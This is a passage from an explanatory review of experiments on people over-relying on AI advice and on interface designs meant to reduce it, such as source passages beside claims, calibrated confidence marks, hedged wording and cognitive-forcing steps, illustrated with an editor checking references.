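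Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In five, they judge that the explanation allowed verification, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The pair also did better in three of the other 24, but in those cases people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

This pattern supports the argument, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, knowing the results. One of their five successes is a study of the trivia game Quiz Bowl. Bansal and colleagues, including both Fok and Weld, had earlier listed that study among those in which the AI would have done better alone.

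The maze results also show that being able to verify an answer isn't enough to reduce over-reliance, since highlighted paths didn't reduce it in the small mazes. Checking the answer has to take less effort than doing the task.

The book review results suggest that explanations can help even when they don't let people verify the AI's answer. Highlighted words can't prove that a review is positive, yet people who saw them did better when the AI was wrong. Fok and Weld allow for something like this, since an explanation can be odd enough to reveal the error. But users can't count on a wrong answer coming with an odd explanation, especially from an LLM that writes fluently.

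A failed check may also leave the right answer unknown. If the highlighted path crosses a wall, the maze may still have another way out. Similarly, if a passage doesn't support a claim, readers have a reason to doubt the claim, but another passage may support it.

### Source documents beside the claim

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested explanations when people could check the sources. They gave 208 crowd workers eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with a verdict from a mid-sized LLM, a figure for the model's certainty and two short source documents that participants could open in the same window. The model was wrong on half the claims. Participants had up to five minutes per claim to choose between using the verdict and doing more research.

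One group saw only the verdict and the certainty figure. A second group also saw a written explanation of the verdict, which referred to the documents. For a third group, the explanation instead covered why the model was more or less certain, for example because two passages conflicted.

| Group | Used the verdict when it was right | Used it when it was wrong | Opened both documents for every claim |
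|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |
| Verdict and certainty only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |

The groups differed in how often they used the verdicts, but those differences could easily be chance. So the explanations didn't make people noticeably better at judging the verdicts, but they didn't noticeably increase over-reliance either. Warren and colleagues suggest that an explanation tied to specific evidence makes flaws easier to spot. Several participants reported noticing errors in the AI's logic when its explanation didn't match a document.

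People who saw a written explanation were less likely to open every document. This did no measurable harm in the experiment, perhaps because the explanations quoted or summarised the relevant passages and the researchers had edited them for quality. A tool that writes less reliable summaries could discourage people from opening the sources where they would have found the errors.

Across all groups, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. In earlier studies that linked to outside pages, 10 to 28% of participants clicked a link. Placing the evidence in the same window probably helped, but participants also knew their job was to evaluate the AI.

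All three groups had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents reduced over-reliance. It is also hard to compare how often participants followed wrong advice with the rates in other studies, because participants could decline a verdict without giving an answer of their own.

A pilot test shows the effect of the documents more clearly. When participants were asked directly whether a claim was true, they often read the documents and paid little attention to the AI's verdict or explanation. The researchers were studying explanations, so they changed the question to draw attention back to the AI. For a publisher, it would be good if readers focused on the documents.

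Participants were worse at judging the documents. The researchers had withheld the sources' names, so some participants looked for other signs of reliability, and several trusted a document more because it contained statistics. A tool should therefore name the source of each passage, since statistics alone can make a poor source look authoritative.

### One wrong claim shown in three ways

Suppose an editor is checking a manuscript that says a new drug shortened hospital stays by four days, citing a trial. An AI assistant marks the claim as correct. In the trial, patients stayed an average of nine days with the drug and ten without it, and the four-day difference applied only to patients over 80. The effort needed to find the mistake depends on what the assistant displays. The times below are assumed for illustration.

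| What the assistant shows | What the editor must do to find the error | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A rationale: the drug reduces inflammation, so patients recovered faster and went home four days sooner | Find the trial report herself, locate the result for all patients and compare it with the claim | 15 minutes |
| A link to the 60-page report | Open the report, locate the result for all patients, avoid confusing it with results for smaller groups and compare it with the claim | 10 minutes |
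| The source passage: "Across all patients, the average stay was 9 days with the drug and 10 without it" | Read the sentence, subtract nine from ten and compare the result with the claim | 30 seconds |

The rationale offers a plausible cause for an effect that didn't occur. An editor who knows the field might doubt that any such drug could save four days, but other readers couldn't find the error from the rationale. The rationale may even make them more confident, because they now have a reason for the claim.

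The link lets her find out whether the claim is true but leaves most of the work to her. By the checking formula, opening the report is worthwhile only when more than about 21% of such claims are wrong, while reading the passage is worthwhile when about 1% are. This assumes, as before, an hour lost per published error and an 80% chance of catching each error.

Even showing her the passage doesn't guarantee that she will notice the discrepancy. Ben read a title page without taking in the year, and he could read "9 days" and "10 without it" without subtracting. The assistant could help by putting the claim's "four days" next to the two figures.

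### Evidence chosen by the system

These findings suggest that a tool should show, beside each claim, the shortest passage from a named source that would let the user see whether the claim is wrong. If no such passage exists, as with a forecast, the designer shouldn't expect an explanation to protect users from the tool's errors.

The rule has a serious limit because the tool usually chooses the passage. In the drug example, the assistant might display a different sentence from the same report: "The average stay was four days shorter with the drug." If the heading above that sentence is "Patients over 80", the result applies only to those patients. An editor who sees only the sentence could quickly accept a false claim, even though the quotation is exact and the source is reliable.

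Warren and colleagues warn that an AI could mislead people by quoting evidence out of context. One of the claims in their experiment came from such a quotation. A widely shared image quoted a text as saying that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The original text said this about poorly placed windmills and added that one on a good site could repay the energy in three years or less. Participants seemed fairly alert to quotations taken out of context, but the documents were short, and the researchers didn't test selective quotation separately.

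A tool can reduce the danger by showing each passage with its heading and surrounding sentences, and by showing the best evidence against the claim as well as for it. Both make checking take longer. Showing contrary evidence also works only if the tool finds it, and an assistant that missed the overall result when assessing the claim may well miss it again when searching for objections.

A publisher can test for this by planting errors in which the quotation is genuine but its context changes the meaning. If editors catch claims that contradict the displayed passage but miss errors of this kind, a better display of the same passage won't help them. When a mistake would be serious, they will have to open the source and read around the quotation.

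## Whether confidence signals and warnings help

Opening sources takes time, so an editor who can't check everything needs to know which suggestions are most likely to be wrong. The reference-checking software could offer her four kinds of display:

| Display | Example | What the editor can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | "This software can make mistakes" beside every verdict | Errors are possible |
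| Overall accuracy figure | "Correct on 95% of references" | Whether checking is worthwhile on average |
| Confidence signal for each output | "Year should be 1998 (70% confidence)" | Which verdicts to check first |
| Mark on the doubtful part | The proposed year in red, the author's name in plain type | Which detail to check first |

A confidence signal is a number, colour or phrase that indicates how likely an output is to be right. Confidence signals and marks can direct an editor to an error if they track the software's actual mistakes. Disclaimers and overall accuracy figures can't, because they are the same whether a verdict is right or wrong, though they may make her more careful in general.

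### Calibration

A confidence signal is calibrated if the stated confidence matches how often the outputs are right. For example, about 90 of every 100 verdicts given 90% confidence should be right, and about 60 of every 100 given 60% confidence. If only 75 of every 100 verdicts given 90% confidence are right, the software is overconfident about them.

The editor can use calibrated confidence scores directly in the checking formula. In the earlier example, a four-minute check was worthwhile when the error rate was above 8.3%, so she should check any verdict with a confidence score below about 92%. But if the software shows 95% confidence for verdicts that are right only 85% of the time, she will skip them all. Checking 100 such verdicts would have taken 400 minutes and saved 720.

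To be useful, a confidence score has to be lower on wrong verdicts than on right ones, as well as calibrated. If the software is right on 80% of references and shows "80%" beside every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but the editor can't tell which ones to check.

### General disclaimers

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) note in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* that the major chatbot platforms all warn of possible mistakes, yet users often accept wrong answers uncritically. The students in Skitka's and Lyell's experiments also over-relied heavily on automation despite a warning. Neither experiment had an unwarned group for comparison, so the warnings may have helped somewhat.

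Few studies have directly tested disclaimers. Villavicencio and colleagues cite Metzger and colleagues' finding that disclaimers about an LLM's limitations can reduce over-trust, though lower trust doesn't always mean less reliance.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a reminder to verify the information, worded identically after every piece of advice. The paper acknowledges that a fixed disclaimer may lose its effect with long-term use, and suggests varying its appearance or showing it only when errors are especially likely. The second option would make the disclaimer a rough confidence signal. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of disclaimers in medicine and finance, notes that the same standard text often appears on many different kinds of response. A disclaimer that appears beside both a cake recipe and a drug dose gives users no reason to treat the dose with more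 care.

A warning can be more specific when its writer knows how the output is likely to mislead. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) used two versions of a warning. The general one explained that LLMs can make honest mistakes or present one side of an issue. The specific one added that the AI had been instructed to persuade the reader to agree or disagree on a particular question. Readers can correct for a slant they know about, but the maker of a reference checker seldom knows in advance which way the tool will err.

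### Coloured figures in a search tool

Marks on individual figures worked much better in an early test of LLM-based search. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 90 people to play the owner of a delivery service and choose between pairs of cars. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some participants used a traditional search engine, and the others used a tool built on GPT-3.5. Four comparisons were routine, but in the fifth the tool often gave one large car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made that car look like the worse choice.

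| | Traditional search | LLM-based search |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per comparison | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Right choices, routine comparisons | 92% | 95% |
| Right choices, misleading comparison | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the search experience, out of 5 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

The tool halved the time without lowering accuracy on routine comparisons, and people liked it much better. On the misleading comparison, accuracy fell by half. Thirty of the 51 people with the tool asked only one question about that pair, and all 30 made a choice that matched the tool's answer, which was wrong for 23 of them and right for seven. People rated the two kinds of search as about equally reliable, so those whom the tool misled apparently didn't notice.

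In a second experiment, 120 people used a similar tool built on GPT-3, which let the researchers see the probability of each generated number. One group saw measurements with a probability of 50% or less in red and the rest in green. Another saw only the red marks, and a third saw plain text. On the misleading comparison, 26% of those who saw plain text chose the right car, compared with 58% of those who saw both colours and 53% of those who saw only red.

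The marks worked mainly by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among participants whose first question covered the whole misleading comparison, 15 of 31 with marks asked a useful follow-up question, compared with 2 of 19 without them. On the routine comparison just before it, the numbers were 5 of 24 with marks and 2 of 19 without. The marks increased checking much more when the answer was wrong than when it was right, as a confidence signal should.

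The conditions were unusually favourable, though. Spatharioti and colleagues gave the model the correct measurements for every question except the first one about the misleading pair, so errors tended to appear where the marks were red, and a second question usually produced the right answer. Even so, more than 40% of people who saw the marks chose the wrong car. In ordinary use, a model may repeat its mistake, and the user may take the repetition as confirmation.

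### Expressions of doubt

An LLM can also express doubt in words. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this with 404 people who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers presented as coming from a fictional search engine, though the researchers had taken them from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023. Four of the eight answers were wrong. In one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and in another, half began with an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". All participants could use the internet.

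| | No AI | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |

First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure", made people significantly less likely to agree with the AI and significantly more accurate. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear", had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. The two groups with hedges didn't differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so this is only weak evidence that first-person hedges work better, though Kim and colleagues conclude that the exact wording matters.

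A comparison of answers within each group points the other way. These are the shares of questions that people answered correctly:

| | Answer without a hedge | Answer with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| First-person group, AI right | 92.2% | 89.2% |
| First-person group, AI wrong | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, AI right | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| Impersonal group, AI wrong | 32.8% | 48.0% |

Impersonal hedges changed people's answers more than first-person hedges did, for better and for worse. The first-person group did better overall partly because its members were also more accurate when the system gave a wrong answer without a hedge. Seeing some hedges may have made them more cautious about the whole system, or the groups may have differed by chance. The analysis was exploratory and its estimates are imprecise.

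The second table also shows why hedges need to track errors. The researchers placed them at random, regardless of whether the answer was right. A first-person hedge raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 when the AI was right. Random first-person hedges therefore improve overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than 3.0 / (3.0 + 8.4), or 26%, of the time. For impersonal hedges, the figure is 43%. Half of the answers in this experiment were wrong, so even random hedges improved overall accuracy. If people reacted the same way to a tool that errs 5% of the time, random first-person hedges would lower accuracy by about 2.4 points.

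Hedges can also put people off a tool. Participants who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system than those who saw impersonal hedges or no hedges, and one complained that it was "very non-committal". A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot therefore has a reason to make it sound confident.

People seem to react to phrases of confidence in large steps. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer after different openings:

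| Opening | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The published shares are all multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be chance, but the gap between doubt and certainty is not. Most people relied on "I would answer", even though it expresses no certainty. A plain answer may therefore sound fairly confident, and designers can't assume that leaving out "certain" will make users cautious.

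### A test with a newer model

Villavicencio and colleagues adapted Kim's measures for an experiment with 192 people and answers from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The eight medical questions came from the same dataset as Kim's, and again half the answers were wrong. But the signals were numbers and colours instead of phrases, so the experiment doesn't directly replicate the effect of hedges. One group saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole answer. Another saw a diagram with a number for each step of the reasoning. A third saw each word shaded according to how unlikely the model had been to generate it.

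| | No signal | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

None of the signals significantly changed accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI about six percentage points more often, whether it was right or wrong. Perhaps a few dark words made the rest of the answer look safe. The shading also reflects the model's uncertainty about which word to use, rather than whether a claim is true. A model may give "large" and "big" similar probabilities, which doesn't matter, and then give a wrong date a very high probability.

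The figures for each step reduced checking. People who saw them opened a supplied link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no signal, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. One participant saw no need to verify because the tool had already summarised the key information. The drop in checking didn't measurably lower accuracy here, but it is still worrying because *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers.

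The three kinds of signal differed in how the researchers calculated them, how they drew them and how much detail they gave, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. The quality of the signals may better explain why accuracy didn't improve. Spatharioti's team made sure the marks tracked errors, while Villavicencio's team deliberately kept the model's own estimates, which are often high even for wrong answers. The medical questions were also harder than looking up a car's dimensions.

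### A traffic light for physicians

Software can also get its confidence signal from other models. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested such a signal. In the team's earlier trial, planted errors had misled physicians despite 20 hours of AI training. In the new trial, 72 physicians with AI training each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a confidence rating and a traffic light.

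ClinicalTrials.Veeva, a trial registry site, describes the light's design. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in every recommendation. GPT-5.1 had also given the recommendations, so only the other two models were independent raters. The light was red if the average confidence was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests, orange if it was at or above that figure but below 100%, and green only at 100%. If the test accuracy were 90%, an average of 85% would turn the light red and 95% would turn it orange.

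Physicians who saw these displays scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score covers supporting evidence and next steps as well as the diagnosis, so the gain doesn't mean that 7.6% more diagnoses were right. The interval includes both trivial and large benefits.

The trial can't show which display produced the gain, because every physician saw both or neither. The accuracy figure may have made them more careful throughout, the light may have pointed them to the cases with wrong recommendations, or the two may have worked only in combination. To find out, the researchers would need four groups: neither display, the figure alone, the light alone, and both. With 72 physicians, each group would have 18 people, and a comparison between any two groups would have a margin of error of about nine points, which is more than the whole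 effect. The light seems more likely to be the cause, because it was the only display that changed from case to case. The accuracy figure probably overstated how good the advice was, since half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong.

The abstract also gives only a single difference for all six cases. If the displays had no effect when the advice was correct, the gain on the three faulty cases was about 15 points. If they made physicians doubt good advice and lowered their scores by five points on the correct cases, the gain on the faulty ones was about 20. A hospital would need to know which is true, because with a tool that is wrong in one case out of 20, the second pattern would lower the average score by almost four points.

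The planted errors may also have been easier for the models to detect than natural ones. GPT-5.1 rated advice that the researchers had altered, and it might have been much more confident in a mistake of its own. The other two models could make the same mistake if they were trained on similar texts. A trial with natural errors would be a harder test of the light and more useful to a hospital.

### Overconfident signals and false marks

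Simply asking a model how sure it is may be useless for choosing what to check. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Harsha and colleagues in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, however good or bad their explanations were. An editor who checked only verdicts with confidence below 92% would check almost nothing, even if a quarter of the verdicts were wrong. The paper also cites 2025 work by Ulmer and colleagues, who found that models rarely hedge because they tend to favour decisive answers.

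A designer can correct some of this by testing the model on references with known answers. If verdicts labelled 95% are right 85% of the time, the software can show 85% instead. But the right and wrong verdicts will then all show 85%, so the editor still can't tell them apart.

False warnings can also damage good work. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* describes an experiment in which teachers graded identical papers alongside reports from software that estimates how much of a text AI has written. When the report highlighted some ordinary, formulaic sentences in red, teachers gave lower scores for language, even if the overall estimate of AI use was low. An editor might start rewriting a correct sentence because the software highlighted it.

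### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond to fewer warnings after receiving many that turned out not to matter. It is a form of the disuse that Parasuraman and Riley trace to false alarms, and it limits how many outputs a tool can usefully mark.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 references contain an error that the software has overlooked, and the designer can choose between two settings for its red marks:

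| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Correct references marked | 98 of 980 | 10 of 980 |
| Share of marks that are real errors | 14% | 50% |
| Time to check every marked reference | 456 minutes | 80 minutes |

The sensitive setting marks more errors, but about six of every seven marks are false. If the editor gets tired of false marks and checks only half of the marked references, she will look at about eight errors. If she checked every mark under the strict setting, she would look at ten errors in less than half the time. The better setting therefore depends on both how many errors the software can detect and how people respond to the marks after weeks of use.

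Spatharioti, Kim, Villavicencio and Qazi each tested people in a single session, so their results can't show whether the effects last. A publisher could find out by recording how often editors open the source for a marked reference in the first week and again after three months. If editors open sources less often while the marks remain as accurate, they are probably growing tired of the marks.

### Errors without a mark

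Warning marks can also make unmarked text look safe. One of Kim's participants wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time." If an editor assumes unmarked text is correct, she will find it harder to catch errors that the software fails to mark. People made such omission errors in the flight, prescribing and mammogram experiments.

Kim's results show no such effect for hedges. When the AI was wrong, people who saw no hedges on any answer were right 33.0% of the time. In the two groups that saw hedges on some answers, people were right 43.6% and 32.8% of the time when the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge. But in those groups, hedges were placed at random on half of the answers. People may trust an answer without a hedge much more when hedges are rare and usually accurate, so a better signal could make over-reliance on those answers worse.

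Even then, the marks may be worth having. With the sensitive setting, an editor who checks only the marked references and catches 80% of their errors will find about 13 of the 20. If she checked all 1,000 references equally well, she would find 16, but it would take her almost 67 hours instead of under eight. Finding three more errors probably doesn't justify the time for a reading list, but it may well for a table of drug doses, in which case the publisher should have editors check the unmarked entries too.

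## Whether delaying or withholding the suggestion helps

Warning marks and hedges accompany a suggestion the editor can already see, but a designer can also change when the suggestion appears. The reference-checking software could, for example, hide its proposed year until the editor had typed in the year she found. This is a form of cognitive forcing, an idea from medicine and aviation, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis make people think again. The software could also show only what it found, without a verdict.

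### Answering first, waiting and asking

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three kinds of cognitive forcing with ordinary explanations. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour from another list. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to replace and what to use instead, and explained how much carbohydrate each replacement would save. It was right for 75% of the meals. For the rest, it suggested replacing an ingredient other than the one with the most carbohydrate.

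The three kinds of forcing were as follows:

- Participants made both choices alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answers.
- Participants waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message said that the AI was processing the image.
- Participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

For comparison, some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, and others had no AI. Each person worked under two conditions, with 12 scored meals in each. The AI was wrong about three of the 12, with these results:

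| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the ingredient the AI suggested | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made the best choice on both steps | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI on both steps | – | 30% | 26% |

The share of people who removed the wrong ingredient on the AI's advice was a quarter lower with forcing. The smaller fall for the whole decision, from 30% to 26%, could be due to chance. People with no AI still did much better on these meals than people who used the AI with forcing.

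Forcing didn't improve accuracy overall. Across all the meals, people removed the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% with immediate explanations, compared with 42% without AI. Because forcing helped when the AI was wrong, the published averages imply that it hurt when the AI was right, lowering accuracy from about 72% to 67%, though this estimate is imprecise and the true loss could be zero. If forcing gains 19 points on wrong suggestions and loses five on right ones, it raises overall accuracy only when the tool is wrong more than 21% of the time (5 / (5 + 19)). With a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, it would lower accuracy by almost four points.

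The three kinds of forcing didn't differ significantly, so the experiment gives designers no basis for choosing among them. Other evidence on having people answer first is mixed. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier study by Green and Chen in which people decided better if they saw the recommendation after making their own decision, but Fogliato's experiment on re-arrest predictions found no clear difference.

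### Who benefits and who objects

Buçinca and colleagues write that people gave their least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The average ratings show a weaker pattern. On a five-point scale, people rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64), but the differences in trust (3.72 compared with 3.91) and in willingness to use the system often (3.62 compared with 3.78) could be due to chance. The stronger evidence is that people who trusted and liked a system more did worse when its suggestions were wrong. But they rated the system after finishing the task, so catching its mistakes may have lowered their opinion of it.

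The researchers also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and divided participants at the median:

| When the AI was wrong | High need for cognition | Low need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Removed the ingredient the AI suggested | 77% with explanations, 57% with forcing | 50% with explanations, 37% with forcing |
| Removed the right ingredient | 8% with explanations, 29% with forcing | 9% with explanations, 26% with forcing |
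| Made the best choice on both steps | 2% with explanations, 11% with forcing | 3% with explanations, 6% with forcing |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy thinking, and so could widen the gap between them and everyone else. The evidence is weak, because over-reliance fell by 20 points in one group and 13 in the other, a difference that could easily be chance in a sample of this size. Both groups also became much better at finding the right ingredient.

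People with a high need for cognition gained the most from the forcing designs, but they were less willing to use them than the plain designs (3.44 compared with 3.75). People with a lower need for cognition showed no such drop. A publisher that removed a forcing step because its most thoughtful editors complained might be taking it away from the people it helped most.

### Advice on request or after a disagreement

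In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man. The study used a real face-recognition model that judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly.

In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer immediately for half of the pairs and could press a key to see it for the other half. They pressed the key for only 27% of those pairs. When they did, they followed the advice more often than when it appeared automatically, probably because they had asked for it when they were unsure. When they didn't, they avoided some of the AI's mistakes but missed some of its right answers. Overall accuracy was about the same either way. A button therefore does little to reduce reliance on the advice among people who press it. In Marcoccia's film experiments, requested answers reduced "I don't know" responses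 about as much as automatic ones.

In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer but could ask for a score showing how similar the two faces were. They asked for it on 20% of the pairs that the AI got wrong and 12% of those it got right, so their doubts were somewhat informative. But people who asked were more likely to reject a correct answer, and offering the score on request brought no overall gain.

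The third experiment, with 86 people, combined answering first with selective advice. In one part, participants saw the AI's answer immediately. In another, they gave their own answer first and saw the AI's only if it was different. They could then change their minds. The percentages below are shares of all pairs:

| Final answer | AI's answer shown immediately | AI's answer shown only after a disagreement |
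|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.3% | 93.2% |
| Wrong, although the AI was right | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Wrong, and the same as the AI's | 2.1% | 2.8% |

The difference in overall accuracy could be due to chance. Kokje and colleagues conclude from the three experiments that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. In this experiment, however, their results were the opposite. Showing the AI's answer only after a disagreement helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. On pairs the AI got wrong, people ended up with its answer 38% of the time when it was delayed in this way, compared with 28% when they saw it immediately.

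Most of those errors were mistakes the person and the AI shared. On 26% of the pairs the AI got wrong, people's first answer matched the AI's, so nothing prompted them to look again. On another 12%, they gave up a right answer after seeing the AI's wrong one. The selective design did better when Kokje and colleagues left out cases in which no advice appeared, but this removed the shared mistakes only from the selective design's results.

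The same problem could arise with references. If an editor and the database have the same wrong year for a paper, software that reports only disagreements won't flag it, and she may take the lack of a warning as confirmation that the year is right.

### Questions about an AI's draft

Having people answer before they see a suggestion is harder to apply to writing. Few people would write their own report before asking an LLM for a draft, and a tool that completes sentences as they type leaves them little time to think of their own wording. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, therefore tested questions that people answered after seeing a draft.

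In the summer of 2025, 214 people reviewed material that GPT-4o had produced for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. Each draft came with a plan listing the steps the AI had followed. In three tasks, the researchers had planted a mistake in the plan, such as a missing step, and the draft contained the same mistake. Participants rated how ready the output was, completed a forcing step, rated it again and wrote feedback. The forcing step differed between four groups:

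- One group chose a step in the plan and identified an assumption behind it.
- One group chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- One group answered both questions.
- The control group only clicked a button to proceed.

People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who considered a failed step accepted the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but no group differed significantly from the control group. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the question about assumptions worked better than a plain button, although the abstract describes it as the most effective at reducing over-reliance. In a statistical model that adjusted for differences between participants, the assumptions group even had lower odds of accurate feedback than the control group. Participants found the question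 about a failed step more helpful.

The control group also had reason to look for mistakes, because everyone had to write feedback and could earn a bonus for doing it well. Someone who just copies a draft into an email has no such task, so a forcing question might make more difference in ordinary use, though the experiment can't show whether it would.

Another way to make people think is to withhold part of the AI's reasoning so that they have to supply it. Researchers tested this form of cognitive forcing, called partial explanation, in 2025. For example, the reference checker could highlight the date on the title page without saying that it differs from the date in the reference. Ghosh and colleagues write that explanation designs of this kind have reduced over-reliance and in some cases helped people learn, without making their immediate decisions less accurate. They also warn that adding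 explanations to a long AI draft could overload the reader.

Results in this field are often mixed. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on many kinds of design change and counted seven with a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five with a negative effect and six with no clear effect.

### Information and commands

The form of a suggestion may matter as well as its timing. Software could use the same database entry to display either "The title page gives 1989 and the reference gives 1998" or "Change 1998 to 1989." The first message describes the difference and leaves the editor to decide what to do about it.

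In a 2001 experiment on aircraft icing, Sarter and Schroeder compared a status display, which gave pilots information about the icing, with a command display, which told them how to respond. Both displays helped pilots handle the icing when the information or commands were accurate. Pilots given inaccurate ones did worse than in the baseline condition, especially with commands and with unfamiliar kinds of icing. Sarter and Schroeder suggest that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the system is perfectly reliable.

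This is probably because a pilot who receives information has to work out the response herself, which gives her a chance to notice that something doesn't fit. But status displays also did harm when they were wrong. If the database took 1989 from a different article with a similar title, either message could mislead the editor.

Jovchevski and colleagues describe an older simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that wasn't on fire. Of the pilots with that checklist, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist. The checklists may have differed in more than the advice. But Parasuraman and Manzey's review also concluded that automation bias tends to increase when a system recommends a specific action instead of only supporting the user's analysis.

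### Systems that withhold a verdict

The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed an approach called evaluative AI, in which the software gives evidence for and against each option the user is considering but doesn't recommend one. If an editor asked about two possible years, the reference checker might show the title page and the publisher's catalogue in support of 1989, and a later book and a library record in support of 1998. The editor would see the evidence against the wrong year even if the software would have recommended that year.

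However, the software still selects the evidence, and listing four items for one year and one for the other is almost the same as suggesting the first year. Reading both lists also takes longer than reading a single suggestion, so the approach suits a few difficult cases better than many routine ones.

A reflection machine instead shows users questions about their own choices. After the editor enters 1998, it might display a question about which page gives that date. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend reflection machines along with defeaters, a term from philosophy for reasons to give up a belief. Both make it harder to accept a conclusion without thinking about it, an effect the researchers call epistemic friction. A reflection machine can display its question even when the user and the software agree, so it could expose some of the shared mistakes that Kokje's selective design missed,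 but it could also make people doubt correct answers.

The experiments described so far tested parts of these proposals. Sarter and Schroeder's status display left the decision to the pilot, as evaluative AI does, but didn't set out the evidence for competing options. Ghosh's participants answered questions about the AI's plan, not their own choice. Danry and colleagues found in 2023 that phrasing causal explanations as questions can help people judge whether a statement is valid. Jovchevski and colleagues argue for their two tools on philosophical grounds. A publisher wanting to use a reflection machine would therefore need to test it with seeded errors, and with enough correct references to see how many good answers its editors abandoned.

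### The cost of slowing people down

People may switch off a tool that slows them down. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision substantially.

Suppose an editor receives 100 suggestions a day and a forcing step takes 20 seconds. Applying it to every suggestion takes about 33 minutes a day, compared with about three minutes for only the ten riskiest.

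To compare the benefits, suppose that five of the 100 suggestions are wrong and that the step lowers the share of wrong suggestions she follows from 64% to 48%, as it did in the meal experiment. As before, each published error takes up 60 minutes of people's time, including ten of the editor's.

| | All 100 suggestions | Ten riskiest, with three of the five errors | Ten chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
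| Editor's time spent on the step | 33 minutes | 3.3 minutes | 3.3 minutes |
| Errors prevented | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Time saved for everyone, including the editor | 48 minutes | 29 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Time saved for the editor alone | 8 minutes | 5 minutes | 1 minute |

Applying the step to every suggestion saves time overall but adds about 25 minutes to the editor's day, so she has good reason to switch it off. Applying it to only the ten riskiest suggestions keeps 60% of the benefit and saves her slightly more time than it takes. It also avoids any harm the step does when advice is correct, as nearly all of the other 90 suggestions are.

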